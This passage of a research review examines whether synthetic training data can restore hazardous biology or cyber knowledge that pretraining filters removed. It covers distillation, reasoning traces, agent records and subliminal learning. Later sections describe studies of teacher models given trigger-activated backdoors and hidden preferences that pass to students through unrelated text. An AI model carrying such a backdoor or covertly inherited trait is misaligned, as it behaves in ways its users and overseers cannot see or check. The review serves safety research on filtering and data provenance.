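Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two corrupted versions of the hazard-related papers. For the "weakly" corrupted version, it was instructed to leave common knowledge alone and change only material at college level or above. It had to replace important numbers, technical vocabulary and names with plausible alternatives, including some invented words, so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. For the "strongly" corrupted version, it was instructed to replace the hazard-related content with high-school material on the parts of a cell,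 keeping each paragraph's main subject but making the result somewhat nonsensical.

O'Brien and colleagues mixed these documents into the midtraining data of models built with the strict filter. On the multiple-choice test, the models then seemed to relearn the proxy knowledge slightly more slowly during fine-tuning attacks. On other evaluations, the false documents were more likely to raise the proxy scores than to lower them. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the method improved on filtering alone.

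They offer two tentative explanations. One is that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the tests. The other is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors in different papers were unrelated and the models probably didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs.

The explanation based on test patterns is most convincing for multiple choice. Models can exploit such patterns much less on the cloze test, so if cloze scores also rose, that may need another explanation.

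One possibility is that the false documents contained true information, because Claude made them by rewriting the papers that had defined the filter's target. The weak prompt explicitly preserved some of the papers' content. The strong prompt preserved their subjects, and the worked example that the researchers gave Claude still includes the correct name of the bacterium that causes the disease it describes. Claude may also have left in other true statements by mistake, or added correct facts from its own memory while replacing the originals.

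O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model can't learn correct facts from incorrect information if the corruption is "done correctly". That's fair, but without a count of the true statements that survived, it's hard to know whether Claude did it correctly. A useful control would be to corrupt general biology papers in the same way. The WMDP team also released 66,360 such papers, chosen to exclude hazard-related topics. If training on the corrupted general papers raised proxy scores just as much, the likely cause would be familiarity with biology. Leftover facts would be a better explanation if only the corrupted hazard-related papers raised the scores.

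Without that control, the experiment is weak evidence that synthetic text returns filtered knowledge. Any facts that did return may well have come from the removed papers in the prompt. The generator would then have been rewriting an unfiltered source, and the experiment would show little about a generator that writes from memory.

### How much of the teacher's text reaches the student

Another way to study the problem is to check whether text that one model (the teacher) has memorised passes to another model trained to imitate it (the student). This training is called distillation, and Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of it in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. In logit distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next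 token.

The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text and used it to train 1.4-billion-parameter students. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a model of the student's size on the same passages without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the comparison model hadn't. The student trained by logit distillation inherited 18 of these (0.9%), and the student trained by sequence distillation inherited 50 (2.6%). Overall, both students memorised less than half as much as the comparison model.

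To make the student's training data for sequence distillation, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it write the rest. If the teacher had memorised a passage, its continuation began with the original text. The student therefore trained on the original wording of all 1,955 passages, but could later recite only 50 of them. This suggests that a student can train on hazardous text in synthetic data without memorising it word for word.

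But a student can learn a fact without memorising a passage. If it reads in twenty different wordings that gallium melts just under 30 °C, it may remember the temperature but be unable to recite any of the twenty, and an exact-match test would not detect what it had learned. The low rate of inheritance may also be specific to this setting. Borkar and colleagues cite work by Dankers and Raunak on machine translation, in which students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised.

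Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared texts by their meaning instead. They used OLMo 2, whose developers have published its post-training data. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version, using a prompting method designed to bring out such data, and looked for the closest match to each in the real training set. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

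Matching by wording suggested that the model repeated almost none of its training data. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this method misses at least nine-tenths of the repetition that embeddings can detect. In one case, the model generated a multiple-choice maths question that had four new wrong options but the same problem and correct answer as a training example, so a student could learn the answer from either version. The two texts scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but about 0.70 for similarity of wording, well below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9.

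The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on roughly 930,000 generated samples in place of the original instruction data. On most tests, it did about as well as a model trained on the original data, but it was much worse at following instructions precisely. They conclude that distillation can amount to indirect training on the teacher's own data. If so, a generator whose post-training included questions and answers on a hazardous subject could pass some of them on in new wording.

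On MMLU, the model trained on generated data scored 60.5% and the model trained on original data scored 61.2%. These similar scores are limited evidence that facts pass through generated data, because both models started from the same pretrained model, which must already have known most of the answers. A fairer test would use facts that the student had never seen. Barbero and colleagues were also deliberately trying to extract training data, and an ordinary request for a textbook chapter would probably produce less of it.

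### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published experiment with matched controls that adds synthetic text from an unfiltered generator to a filtered training set and checks whether the removed knowledge comes back. The claim that synthetic data can undo a knowledge filter is therefore a plausible inference from related experiments.

The closest result is a side experiment by Borkar and colleagues. They removed the 706 passages that their logit-distilled student had memorised, then trained a new student on the remaining data with the same teacher, which had still seen all of the removed passages. The new student memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706, so the removed text apparently didn't return. However, the teacher only supplied probabilities on the remaining web passages and didn't write any text, so it had far less opportunity to express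 what it had memorised than a generator that writes a textbook.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), however, researchers removed the harmful actions from synthetic records of AI agents at work, and students trained on the cleaned records still became just as misaligned as those trained on the originals. Misalignment is a disposition, which can affect a whole record in ways that a filter for harmful actions misses. But a student probably can't learn a fact, such as a melting point, from text that contains no trace of it.

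A convincing test would need at least four student models, all with the same amount of training:

- one with filtered text only
- one with filtered text plus synthetic data from an unfiltered generator
- one with filtered text plus synthetic data from a generator that lacks the knowledge, written from the same prompts
- one with unfiltered text

Researchers would need to compare the generator with a control that lacks the hazardous knowledge, because text on a related subject may raise proxy scores without returning any removed facts. If synthetic data from both raised the scores equally, the generator's hazardous knowledge wouldn't be the cause. They would also need to test rewritten documents separately from text written from memory, and include cloze or open-ended questions.

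The experiment would need modest compute by the standards of the field. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models as they stood at the end of pretraining, so another group could start from these and repeat only the midtraining. A full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, midtraining on 50 billion tokens would take around 1,400 GPU-hours per model, plus the compute needed to generate the synthetic text.

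## How reasoning traces and agent records carry scientific and cyber knowledge

Such an experiment would also have to cover reasoning traces. A textbook chapter or a direct answer contains the facts its prompt called for. A reasoning trace also contains facts the generator used to reach its answer, including some that appear in neither the question nor the final answer.

### How developers make reasoning data

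Developers usually start with a set of questions and have a strong model write a long reasoning trace for each one. They keep the traces that end in the right answer and train a student model on the full text. The student learns to predict every token of the trace, so it learns the facts in the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

In *Learning to Reason* (2025), researchers took 300,000 maths problems from an NVIDIA dataset that already included DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the same problems. A third model compared the final answers with the known ones, and the researchers kept the 242,000 problems that both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had answered correctly. This check covered only the final answers, although DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500.

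Developers can check reasoning traces for programming problems by running the code. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA kept a trace if it led to a working program. When a problem had no tests, NVIDIA generally kept the longer traces, assuming they reflected more thorough analysis.

Some developers don't check answers at all. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data. They tried several ways of discarding bad solutions and found that training on every solution worked about as well, so their final dataset presumably includes many wrong answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) points out that training on reasoning traces rarely requires them to be semantically correct.

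### A worked example with gallium

Suppose a developer has removed gallium's melting point from the web data and now wants traces for chemistry questions. One question is how much heat it takes to melt 10 g of gallium that starts at 20 °C, with 40, 400, 840 and 4,000 joules as the options. The generator needs five numbers to solve it.

| What the trace uses | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
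| Mass of gallium | 10 g | Question |
| Starting temperature | 20 °C | Question |
| Melting point | 29.8 °C | Generator |
| Heat to warm 1 g by 1 °C | 0.37 J | Generator |
| Heat to melt 1 g once it is hot enough | 80 J | Generator |

The generator adds the heat for warming the metal to the heat for melting it:

10 × 0.37 × (29.8 − 20) + 10 × 80 ≈ 36 + 800 = 836 J

The teacher model picks 840, its answer passes the check, and the student trains on a trace that states the melting point. Guha and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question, so data like theirs might include the melting point 16 times.

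The trace would also pass the check if the generator misremembered the melting point as 25 °C. The total would then be about 819 J, and 840 J would still be the closest option. Selecting traces by their final answers doesn't test whether each recalled fact is correct or whether the developer wanted the student to know it.

Real reasoning traces contain scientific facts. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) print a school-chemistry solution in which the model concludes from two properties that a metal is probably aluminium, then supplies its molar mass. They also had DeepSeek-R1 extract general scientific facts from its own traces, leaving out anything specific to the question or its answer. Manual checks of 300 traces found no extracted fact that broke these rules.

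When Li and colleagues put facts extracted from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces in a prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 35.27% to 47.19%. Facts from the Qwen model's own traces didn't help. DeepSeek-R1's traces evidently contained useful science that the smaller model either lacked or failed to retrieve.

Generators also add material that the questions don't call for. NVIDIA's audits for *Nemotron 3 Nano* found that some generators occasionally wrote traces and answers that aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA removed these with keyword filters for phrases such as "our values". Listing every fact that a generator might recall about a hazardous subject would be much harder than listing such phrases.

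### What the open datasets contain

Guha and colleagues' dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, and proved a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite its lower benchmark scores. The science questions come from a physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks. Each has 16 solutions, so there are only about 6,250 different science questions. Biology isn't among the chosen sources, so this dataset seems unlikely to restore much of what a biology filter removed. The pipeline selects questions by difficulty and response length and removes overlaps with test questions, but it doesn't screen for hazardous subjects.

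NVIDIA's data for Nemotron 3 Nano is larger and covers more science. The first post-training stage used over 18 million samples. NVIDIA drew partly on graduate-level articles from its pretraining data to produce questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-OSS 120B then wrote the reasoning traces, with Python available for calculations. Even if NVIDIA had removed articles on hazardous biology from those sources, GPT-OSS could still have reproduced some of their contents from its own training while answering a question about a related subject.

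NVIDIA screens this data for broken formatting, heavy repetition, licensing problems and political content. Model judges also check whether the science traces are consistent and keep to the intended question. A separate safety set pairs dangerous prompts with refusals to teach the student to decline some requests, but none of these measures searches the science traces for hazardous knowledge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds another 1.1 million scientific programming answers from GPT-OSS-120B, some in biology and chemistry.

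DeepSeek-R1, another common generator, wrote the programming solutions for Nemotron 3 Nano. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the pretraining data of its base model as plain web pages and e-books. Unless DeepSeek removed hazardous subjects from that data, the model may well have learned them.

### Better reasoning or more facts?

Training on traces may raise a student's science score without teaching it any science. In one of Guha and colleagues' experiments, the students trained only on maths problems. Changing the model that generated the traces from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B raised their average science score from 46.7 to 53.2. Maths traces can't contain much chemistry, so most of that gain probably came from better reasoning or better use of existing knowledge.

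Reasoning and knowledge scores also moved partly independently in midtraining experiments on Olmo 3. When Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic reasoning data in a short test run, a maths score rose from 18.4 to 26.8, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.2 to 53.7. Quiz questions made from Reddit threads raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 and slightly lowered the maths score. The quiz data also gave the model practice with multiple-choice questions, so its MMLU gain may overstate how many facts the model learned.

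To answer this question, Li and colleagues trained two small models on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using 462,000 maths examples in one version and 512,000 science and engineering examples in another. The table shows GPQA accuracy in percent. In the last column, the untrained model received facts from DeepSeek-R1's traces in its prompt.

| Student | No training | Maths traces | Science traces | No training, facts in prompt |
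|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.27 | 39.47 | 41.63 | 47.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.13 | 36.16 | 38.95 | 43.57 |

Maths traces alone produced most of the improvement. To find out why, Li and colleagues collected the scientific facts that the maths-trained students used on GPQA and wrote direct questions about them. The original Qwen model answered 72.30% of these correctly and the maths-trained one 73.02%. Llama's score fell slightly, from 70.94% to 68.94%. The students had become better at bringing up relevant facts they already knew, but hadn't learned more science.

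This could matter for a filtered student, because filters miss some documents. Suppose a few pages on gallium got through, and the student learned the metal's melting point too weakly to recall it. Training on maths traces might make the student able to recall it, raising its score even though no synthetic document mentioned gallium. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues didn't test filtered students.

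The science traces added another two to three points on GPQA. The gain could come from new facts or from practice with scientific questions. It also wasn't consistent across benchmarks, since the maths-trained Qwen model outscored the science-trained one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. To tell whether the science-trained student models learned new facts, researchers would need to ask them directly about facts that appear in their traces and that they didn't know before training.

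### What medical students learned from a stronger teacher

Medicine is closer than maths to the biology that developers want to filter. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. They tested the model by sampling 64 answers to each question and scoring only the most common one. After training, accuracy on this measure rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

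The student gained 159 correct answers and lost 40. In 123 of the 159 cases, the right option had already been its second most common answer before training. Only 7 of the 159 were questions it had never answered correctly in 64 attempts each before training. So the student mostly got better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

The student's written reasoning got worse after training. Jiang and colleagues had another model judge each step separately, and the share marked wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them found lower error rates but ranked the models in the same order. Even on questions where the student chose the correct option both before and after training, its error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The student seems to have learned to write like the teacher without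 learning enough medicine to get the details right.

This is some reassurance that training on a generator's traces doesn't automatically give a student the generator's knowledge. But training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a student that was much weaker to begin with, from 48.6% to 67.6% and lowered its error rate from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the traces supplied competence this model had lacked.

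A filtered student may be more like Mistral than Qwen on the subject that a developer removed. It would lack knowledge that the traces could supply, and its good general skills might help it learn from them. Mistral's improvement may partly reflect exam technique, but I think it is still reason enough not to assume that traces will affect a filtered student's knowledge as little as they seem to have affected Qwen's.

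### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* could pick out biology papers by their rare terms, but code that is useful for an attack doesn't stand out that way. A programmer repairing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to read the program and understand why it fails, and they use the same programming languages and many of the same tools. Removing everything that teaches those skills would make the student model a poor programmer.

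In a trace, a generator could restore the details of a known software flaw, just as it restored gallium's melting point. But a student might become better at finding flaws by training on ordinary programming exercises, even if the generator contained no knowledge of attacks. The developer's claim that the student lacks cyber ability would then be wrong, even though none of the filtered-out text had returned.

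Ordinary programming data is plentiful. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA collected about 165,000 programming problems, mostly from competitions, and trained on 4.2 million traces for them. Few of these are likely to mention security, so a filter for cyber terms would remove little of the data.

### Procedures in agent records

Developers also train models on records of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. A record usually contains the task, the agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. A student model can learn a procedure from these records, including what to inspect first, when to use each command and what to do when a command fails or returns an error. A textbook may list the same commands without explaining when to use them or how to handle failures.

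For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, agents running Qwen3-Coder-480B explored the code of real software projects, reproduced faults that people had reported and tried to fix them. Qwen3-Coder and another open model, Kimi-K2, also produced records of tasks such as data analysis and file handling in a terminal, where the user types commands directly to the computer. This work is legitimate, but finding and reproducing faults is also part of developing an attack.

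*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much students learn from the written reasoning in agent records. Students trained on full records completed 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the success rate fell to 33.6%. When they instead cut each passage of reasoning off after 500 characters, it fell to 31.0%, probably because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. A developer who deletes or shortens the reasoning to reduce the knowledge in agent records would therefore also make the student less capable, and the remaining commands may still teach the procedure.

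Agent records can also contain facts from outside the generator. An agent that searches the web may open a page that the developer removed from the pretraining data, and the record will then include some of that page's text. To prevent this, the developer would have to filter the text that the tools return as well as the text that the generator writes.

### Missing measurements for cyber

It is uncertain how programming traces and agent records affect a filtered student's cyber knowledge. No well-known study compares a filtered student's WMDP-Cyber scores before and after it trains on them. The filtering experiments on text removed biology, medicine or information about weapons, so they don't show how well a cyber filter works even without synthetic data.

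The nearest available result measures compliance with harmful requests. Guha and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a set of 400 such requests that covers cybercrime and breaking into computer systems, as well as unrelated subjects such as misinformation. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a maximally harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o, to 14.5% of the requests. After training on OpenThoughts3, which had no safety data, it did so for 55.5%. The researchers attribute the increase to damage to the model's earlier safety training. Better general ability may also have made some answers more useful. Because the score combines all subjects, it can't show how much of the increase came from cyber knowledge.

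WMDP-Cyber would only partly fill this gap, because a student could learn from agent records how to carry out a multi-step task and still do no better on its multiple-choice questions. Researchers would also need practical tests in a closed environment, such as finding and repairing faults in programs written for the purpose. As with biology, they would need a control group of students trained on an equal amount of ordinary programming data instead of security-related records.

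## Whether knowledge passes through data that never mentions it

A good enough filter could find a fact stated in a textbook chapter or a reasoning trace. But since 2025, researchers have shown that a student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. If hazardous knowledge could return this way, no filter based on the text's content would stop it. The evidence for this kind of transfer is fairly strong for preferences and behaviour but much weaker for facts. The result also depends heavily on whether the student trains on the teacher's text or on its output probabilities.

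### Training on text and training on probabilities

Sequence distillation and logit distillation, which Borkar and colleagues compared, expose different amounts of the teacher. Suppose a teacher has written "Gallium melts at about" and gives "30" a probability of 80%, "29" 12% and "28" 1%, with the other 7% spread over tens of thousands of tokens. With sequence distillation, the student sees only the token the teacher picked, which is probably "30". With logit distillation, it sees the whole list. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities.)

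Write p_T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and p_S(v) for the student's. If the teacher picked token x, sequence distillation minimises −log p_S(x). A common form of logit distillation minimises the following sum over the whole vocabulary, which is zero only when the two lists match:

Σ p_T(v) × log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Averaged over enough samples, training on sampled text and logit distillation push the student in the same direction, but samples convey small probabilities slowly. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up about once in 10,000 samples, whereas logit distillation supplies its probability every time.

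Those small probabilities can include words that a filter has kept out of the text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a small teacher model a preference for bears. The student wrote continuations of ordinary passages, the researchers screened out any mention of bears, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The student still came to favour bears. The teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely choices over a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, though other related words may have remained.

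### How a preference passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which mainly used sequence distillation. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. After training, the copy named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before.

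Zur and colleagues suggested that some number tokens are entangled with particular animal tokens, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect still occurred without the entangled tokens. They traced it to a small set of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction at every token. This shift, called a steering vector, slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

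To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they added the shift without the instruction, the student still acquired the preference. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, the shift didn't change the model's stated favourite, and those preferences didn't transfer either. The explanation also accounts for why a shared base model matters, since another model would represent cats by a different direction.

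### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

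The researchers found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. When the preference was for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. When the researchers tested the rank-32 student with an empty system prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%.

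Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only under low-rank training (LoRA). Pretraining and midtraining normally adjust all of a model's weights, so if the effect required LoRA, it would matter much less in those stages.

But "artefact" now looks too strong. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a tiny open model with 160 million parameters. Longer training could strengthen the transfer, but it also damaged the model's ability to predict text. Low-rank training evidently isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still be necessary in the larger chat models that Nief and colleagues used.

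Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between different models, though it was rarer and weaker than between copies of the same model. This matters because many developers generate synthetic data with another company's model. Tang's team tried many training settings and counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every control student. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

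### Why facts are harder to pass on

A student model that learns to prefer cats already represents cats, so training only has to make it favour one of the animals it represents. Choosing one animal out of 64 takes 6 bits, or six yes-or-no answers. Specifying the melting points of 1,000 compounds, each as one of 1,024 possible temperatures, takes 10 bits per compound, or 10,000 in total. Blank and colleagues' single shift can make a model favour something it already represents, but it is hard to see how one direction could store a thousand unrelated values.

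A preference can also affect everything a teacher writes, while a fact usually matters only when its subject comes up. Knowing gallium's melting point would not obviously change how a teacher continues a list of numbers. Transfer of a preference also counts as successful if the student mentions cats slightly more often, but a student that is only slightly more likely to give the right temperature will usually still get it wrong.

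*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether precise new content can pass through data that never mentions it. The researchers used a small neural network with random settings as a rule for turning four whole numbers into four others. No language model could have seen this rule in pretraining, and the teacher, a Qwen model, needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions. The researchers removed any of this text that contained digits or words from the task, and trained a copy of the original Qwen model on the rest.

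The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model's answers explain. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. New content can therefore pass at least partly through unrelated text if the student receives the teacher's probabilities. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

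The student that trained only on the teacher's sampled text learned the format of the task but not the rule. It scored 0.00, but all of its answers were four whole numbers in the right layout, compared with only 0.1% of the original model's answers.

Sampled text did strengthen an ability that the student already had. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. In the best version, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. But the teacher's answers didn't help Nemotron, a model from a different family, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. Direct training took Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

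If knowledge transferred the way letter counting did, hidden transfer might strengthen the traces of a subject that a filter missed. This experiment is only weak evidence for that, because counting letters is a skill that doesn't require stored facts.

### Benchmark knowledge through lists of numbers

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) claim in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that knowledge of a multiple-choice benchmark can pass through lists of numbers. This would be close to the case that matters for filtering, since WMDP has the same format.

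The researchers fine-tuned teachers from two model families, Qwen and Gemma, to answer science questions with a single letter. For GPQA, the teachers trained on all 448 questions in the main set, and the researchers tested the students on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. The teachers therefore trained on every test question, which the researchers intended and acknowledge. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the teachers trained on 1,119 questions and the test used different ones.

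Each teacher then produced 3,000 number lists and 3,000 answers to general questions from Dolly, an open instruction dataset. Students trained on either the lists or the answers, using either the text itself or the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position. None of these four channels contained a benchmark question or answer. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

| Test and student | Before training | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
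|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 24.20 | 27.27 | 26.26 | 27.27 | 29.80 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 26.26 | 29.80 | 29.29 | 31.31 | 29.80 |
| GPQA, Gemma-4B | 29.29 | 31.31 | 28.79 | 35.86 | 35.86 |
| GPQA, Gemma-2B | 25.25 | 29.29 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 28.79 |
| ARC, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.72 | 76.79 | 76.62 | 77.99 | 78.16 |
| ARC, Qwen3-0.6B | 50.00 | 56.31 | 55.46 | 57.25 | 56.66 |
| ARC, Gemma-4B | 89.42 | 89.25 | 88.91 | 90.19 | 89.25 |
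| ARC, Gemma-2B | 77.82 | 77.99 | 77.65 | 78.16 | 76.88 |

Fifteen of the 16 GPQA scores rose, but extra training on any teacher's output might change a student's score. Mansurov and colleagues therefore ran a control for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, repeating all four channels with a clean teacher, the original Qwen3-1.7B without any benchmark training. The last column below converts the differences into numbers of questions, based on the 1,172 in ARC-Challenge's test set.

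| Test and channel | Clean teacher | Benchmark teacher | Difference in points | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers, text | 28.28 | 29.80 | 1.52 | 3 |
| GPQA, numbers, logits | 28.28 | 29.29 | 1.01 | 2 |
| GPQA, Dolly, text | 26.26 | 31.31 | 5.05 | 10 |
| GPQA, Dolly, logits | 25.76 | 29.80 | 4.04 | 8 |
| ARC, numbers, text | 47.44 | 56.31 | 8.87 | 104 |
| ARC, numbers, logits | 51.96 | 55.46 | 3.50 | 41 |
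| ARC, Dolly, text | 49.23 | 57.25 | 8.02 | 94 |
| ARC, Dolly, logits | 48.98 | 56.66 | 7.68 | 90 |

In the GPQA result for number lists as text, the student of the benchmark teacher gained seven correct answers over its starting score, and the student of the clean teacher gained four. This difference of three questions out of 198 is far too small to show that knowledge passed through the numbers.

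The ten-question difference through Dolly text is more interesting but still inconclusive, because the total scores don't show how many questions the two students disagreed on. If they disagreed on only ten, and the benchmark teacher's student was right on all of them, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 tries. If they disagreed on 40 and the split was 25 to 15, chance would produce a gap of ten or more about 15% of the time. All of these GPQA scores are also fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the researchers trained each student only once, so some of the difference could come from luck in training.

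### Did the students learn facts or a format?

The ARC-Challenge differences for Qwen3-0.6B are too large for the choice of test questions to explain, though random variation between training runs may account for some of them. The clean teacher's four students scored from 47.44% to 51.96%, and 2.56 points of the largest difference, 8.87 points, come from a clean student that got worse. But all four differences favour the benchmark teacher, so something probably did pass to the student.

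It's less clear that what passed to the student was knowledge. The ARC teacher never trained on the test questions, so it had no memorised answers to pass on. But it did practise answering with a single letter, and the test scored models by which letter they gave the highest probability. A model can have the relevant knowledge and still lose points on such a test, for example by favouring the letter A. If a student picked up the teacher's improved ability to answer in letters, its score would rise without it learning any science.

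The results for Gemma fit this explanation. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B barely improved because it was already near the top of the scale, at 89.42%. But Gemma-2B started at 77.82%, only about four points above Qwen3-1.7B, and its scores changed by less than one point in every channel, while Qwen3-1.7B gained about three to four. After its own ARC training, the Gemma teacher scored 88.57%, slightly below the original model, so it may have had nothing useful to pass on. Perhaps the Gemma models already handled single-letter answers well, unlike the Qwen models.

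The clean teacher can't settle this because it lacked both the benchmark training and the practice with letters. A better control would be a teacher trained on the same questions in the same format but with the correct answers scrambled. For GPQA, researchers could also train the teacher on half the questions and test the student on both halves. The student should improve mainly on the half the teacher memorised if answers were transferred, and equally on both if it only got better at the format.

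In Dubiński and colleagues' random-network experiment, the student learned the answer layout but none of the content from sampled text. That gives some reason to suspect the format, but the tasks are different enough that the experiment is only a precedent.

### Backdoors and facts that stay hidden until someone asks

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. These teachers refused almost every request that contained certain words or numbers and answered other requests normally. Students trained on sampled text inherited essentially none of this behaviour. Across all triggers and models, they refused 1.7% of triggered requests, compared with 2.2% before training. Students trained on logits refused about 20%, and one Gemma student reached 85.5%.

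The researchers suggest that benchmark training changes the teacher's output almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. A hazardous fact seems more like a backdoor, because it affects the output mainly when the subject comes up. If so, the backdoor result may be the better guide to facts, and it suggests that little hazardous knowledge would pass through unrelated sampled text.

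However, 3,000 examples may have been too few. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number sequences. Students trained on 90,000 sequences with the teacher's probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts. A student trained only on the sampled numbers needed about 3.4 million examples before it first did so, and its rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Synthetic datasets can be much larger than 3.4 million examples, so the failure of a small experiment doesn't rule out slow transfer at scale.

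### How probabilities can reveal withheld facts

An older paper, *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gives the clearest demonstration that probabilities can carry memorised facts. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a GPT-2 model, the teacher, to match 6,000 random number sequences to 1,000 classes. Each sequence's class was assigned at random, so the teacher had to memorise the pairs. They then trained a student model of the same type on the teacher's soft labels, meaning its probabilities for all 1,000 classes, for 80% of the sequences.

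The student chose the right class 65.2% of the time on the remaining 20%, which it had never trained on, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Even a student that received soft labels for only a fifth of the sequences got 21.3% of the rest right.

Simple algebra explains how this can happen. Take a much simpler teacher that scores each input with a weighted sum of 1,000 numbers, and assigns a class according to whether the score is positive or negative. Such a teacher can memorise random classes for nearly 2,000 inputs. Suppose it memorises 1,500, and the student receives the exact scores for 1,200 of them. Each score gives the student one equation in the teacher's 1,000 unknown weights:

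score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

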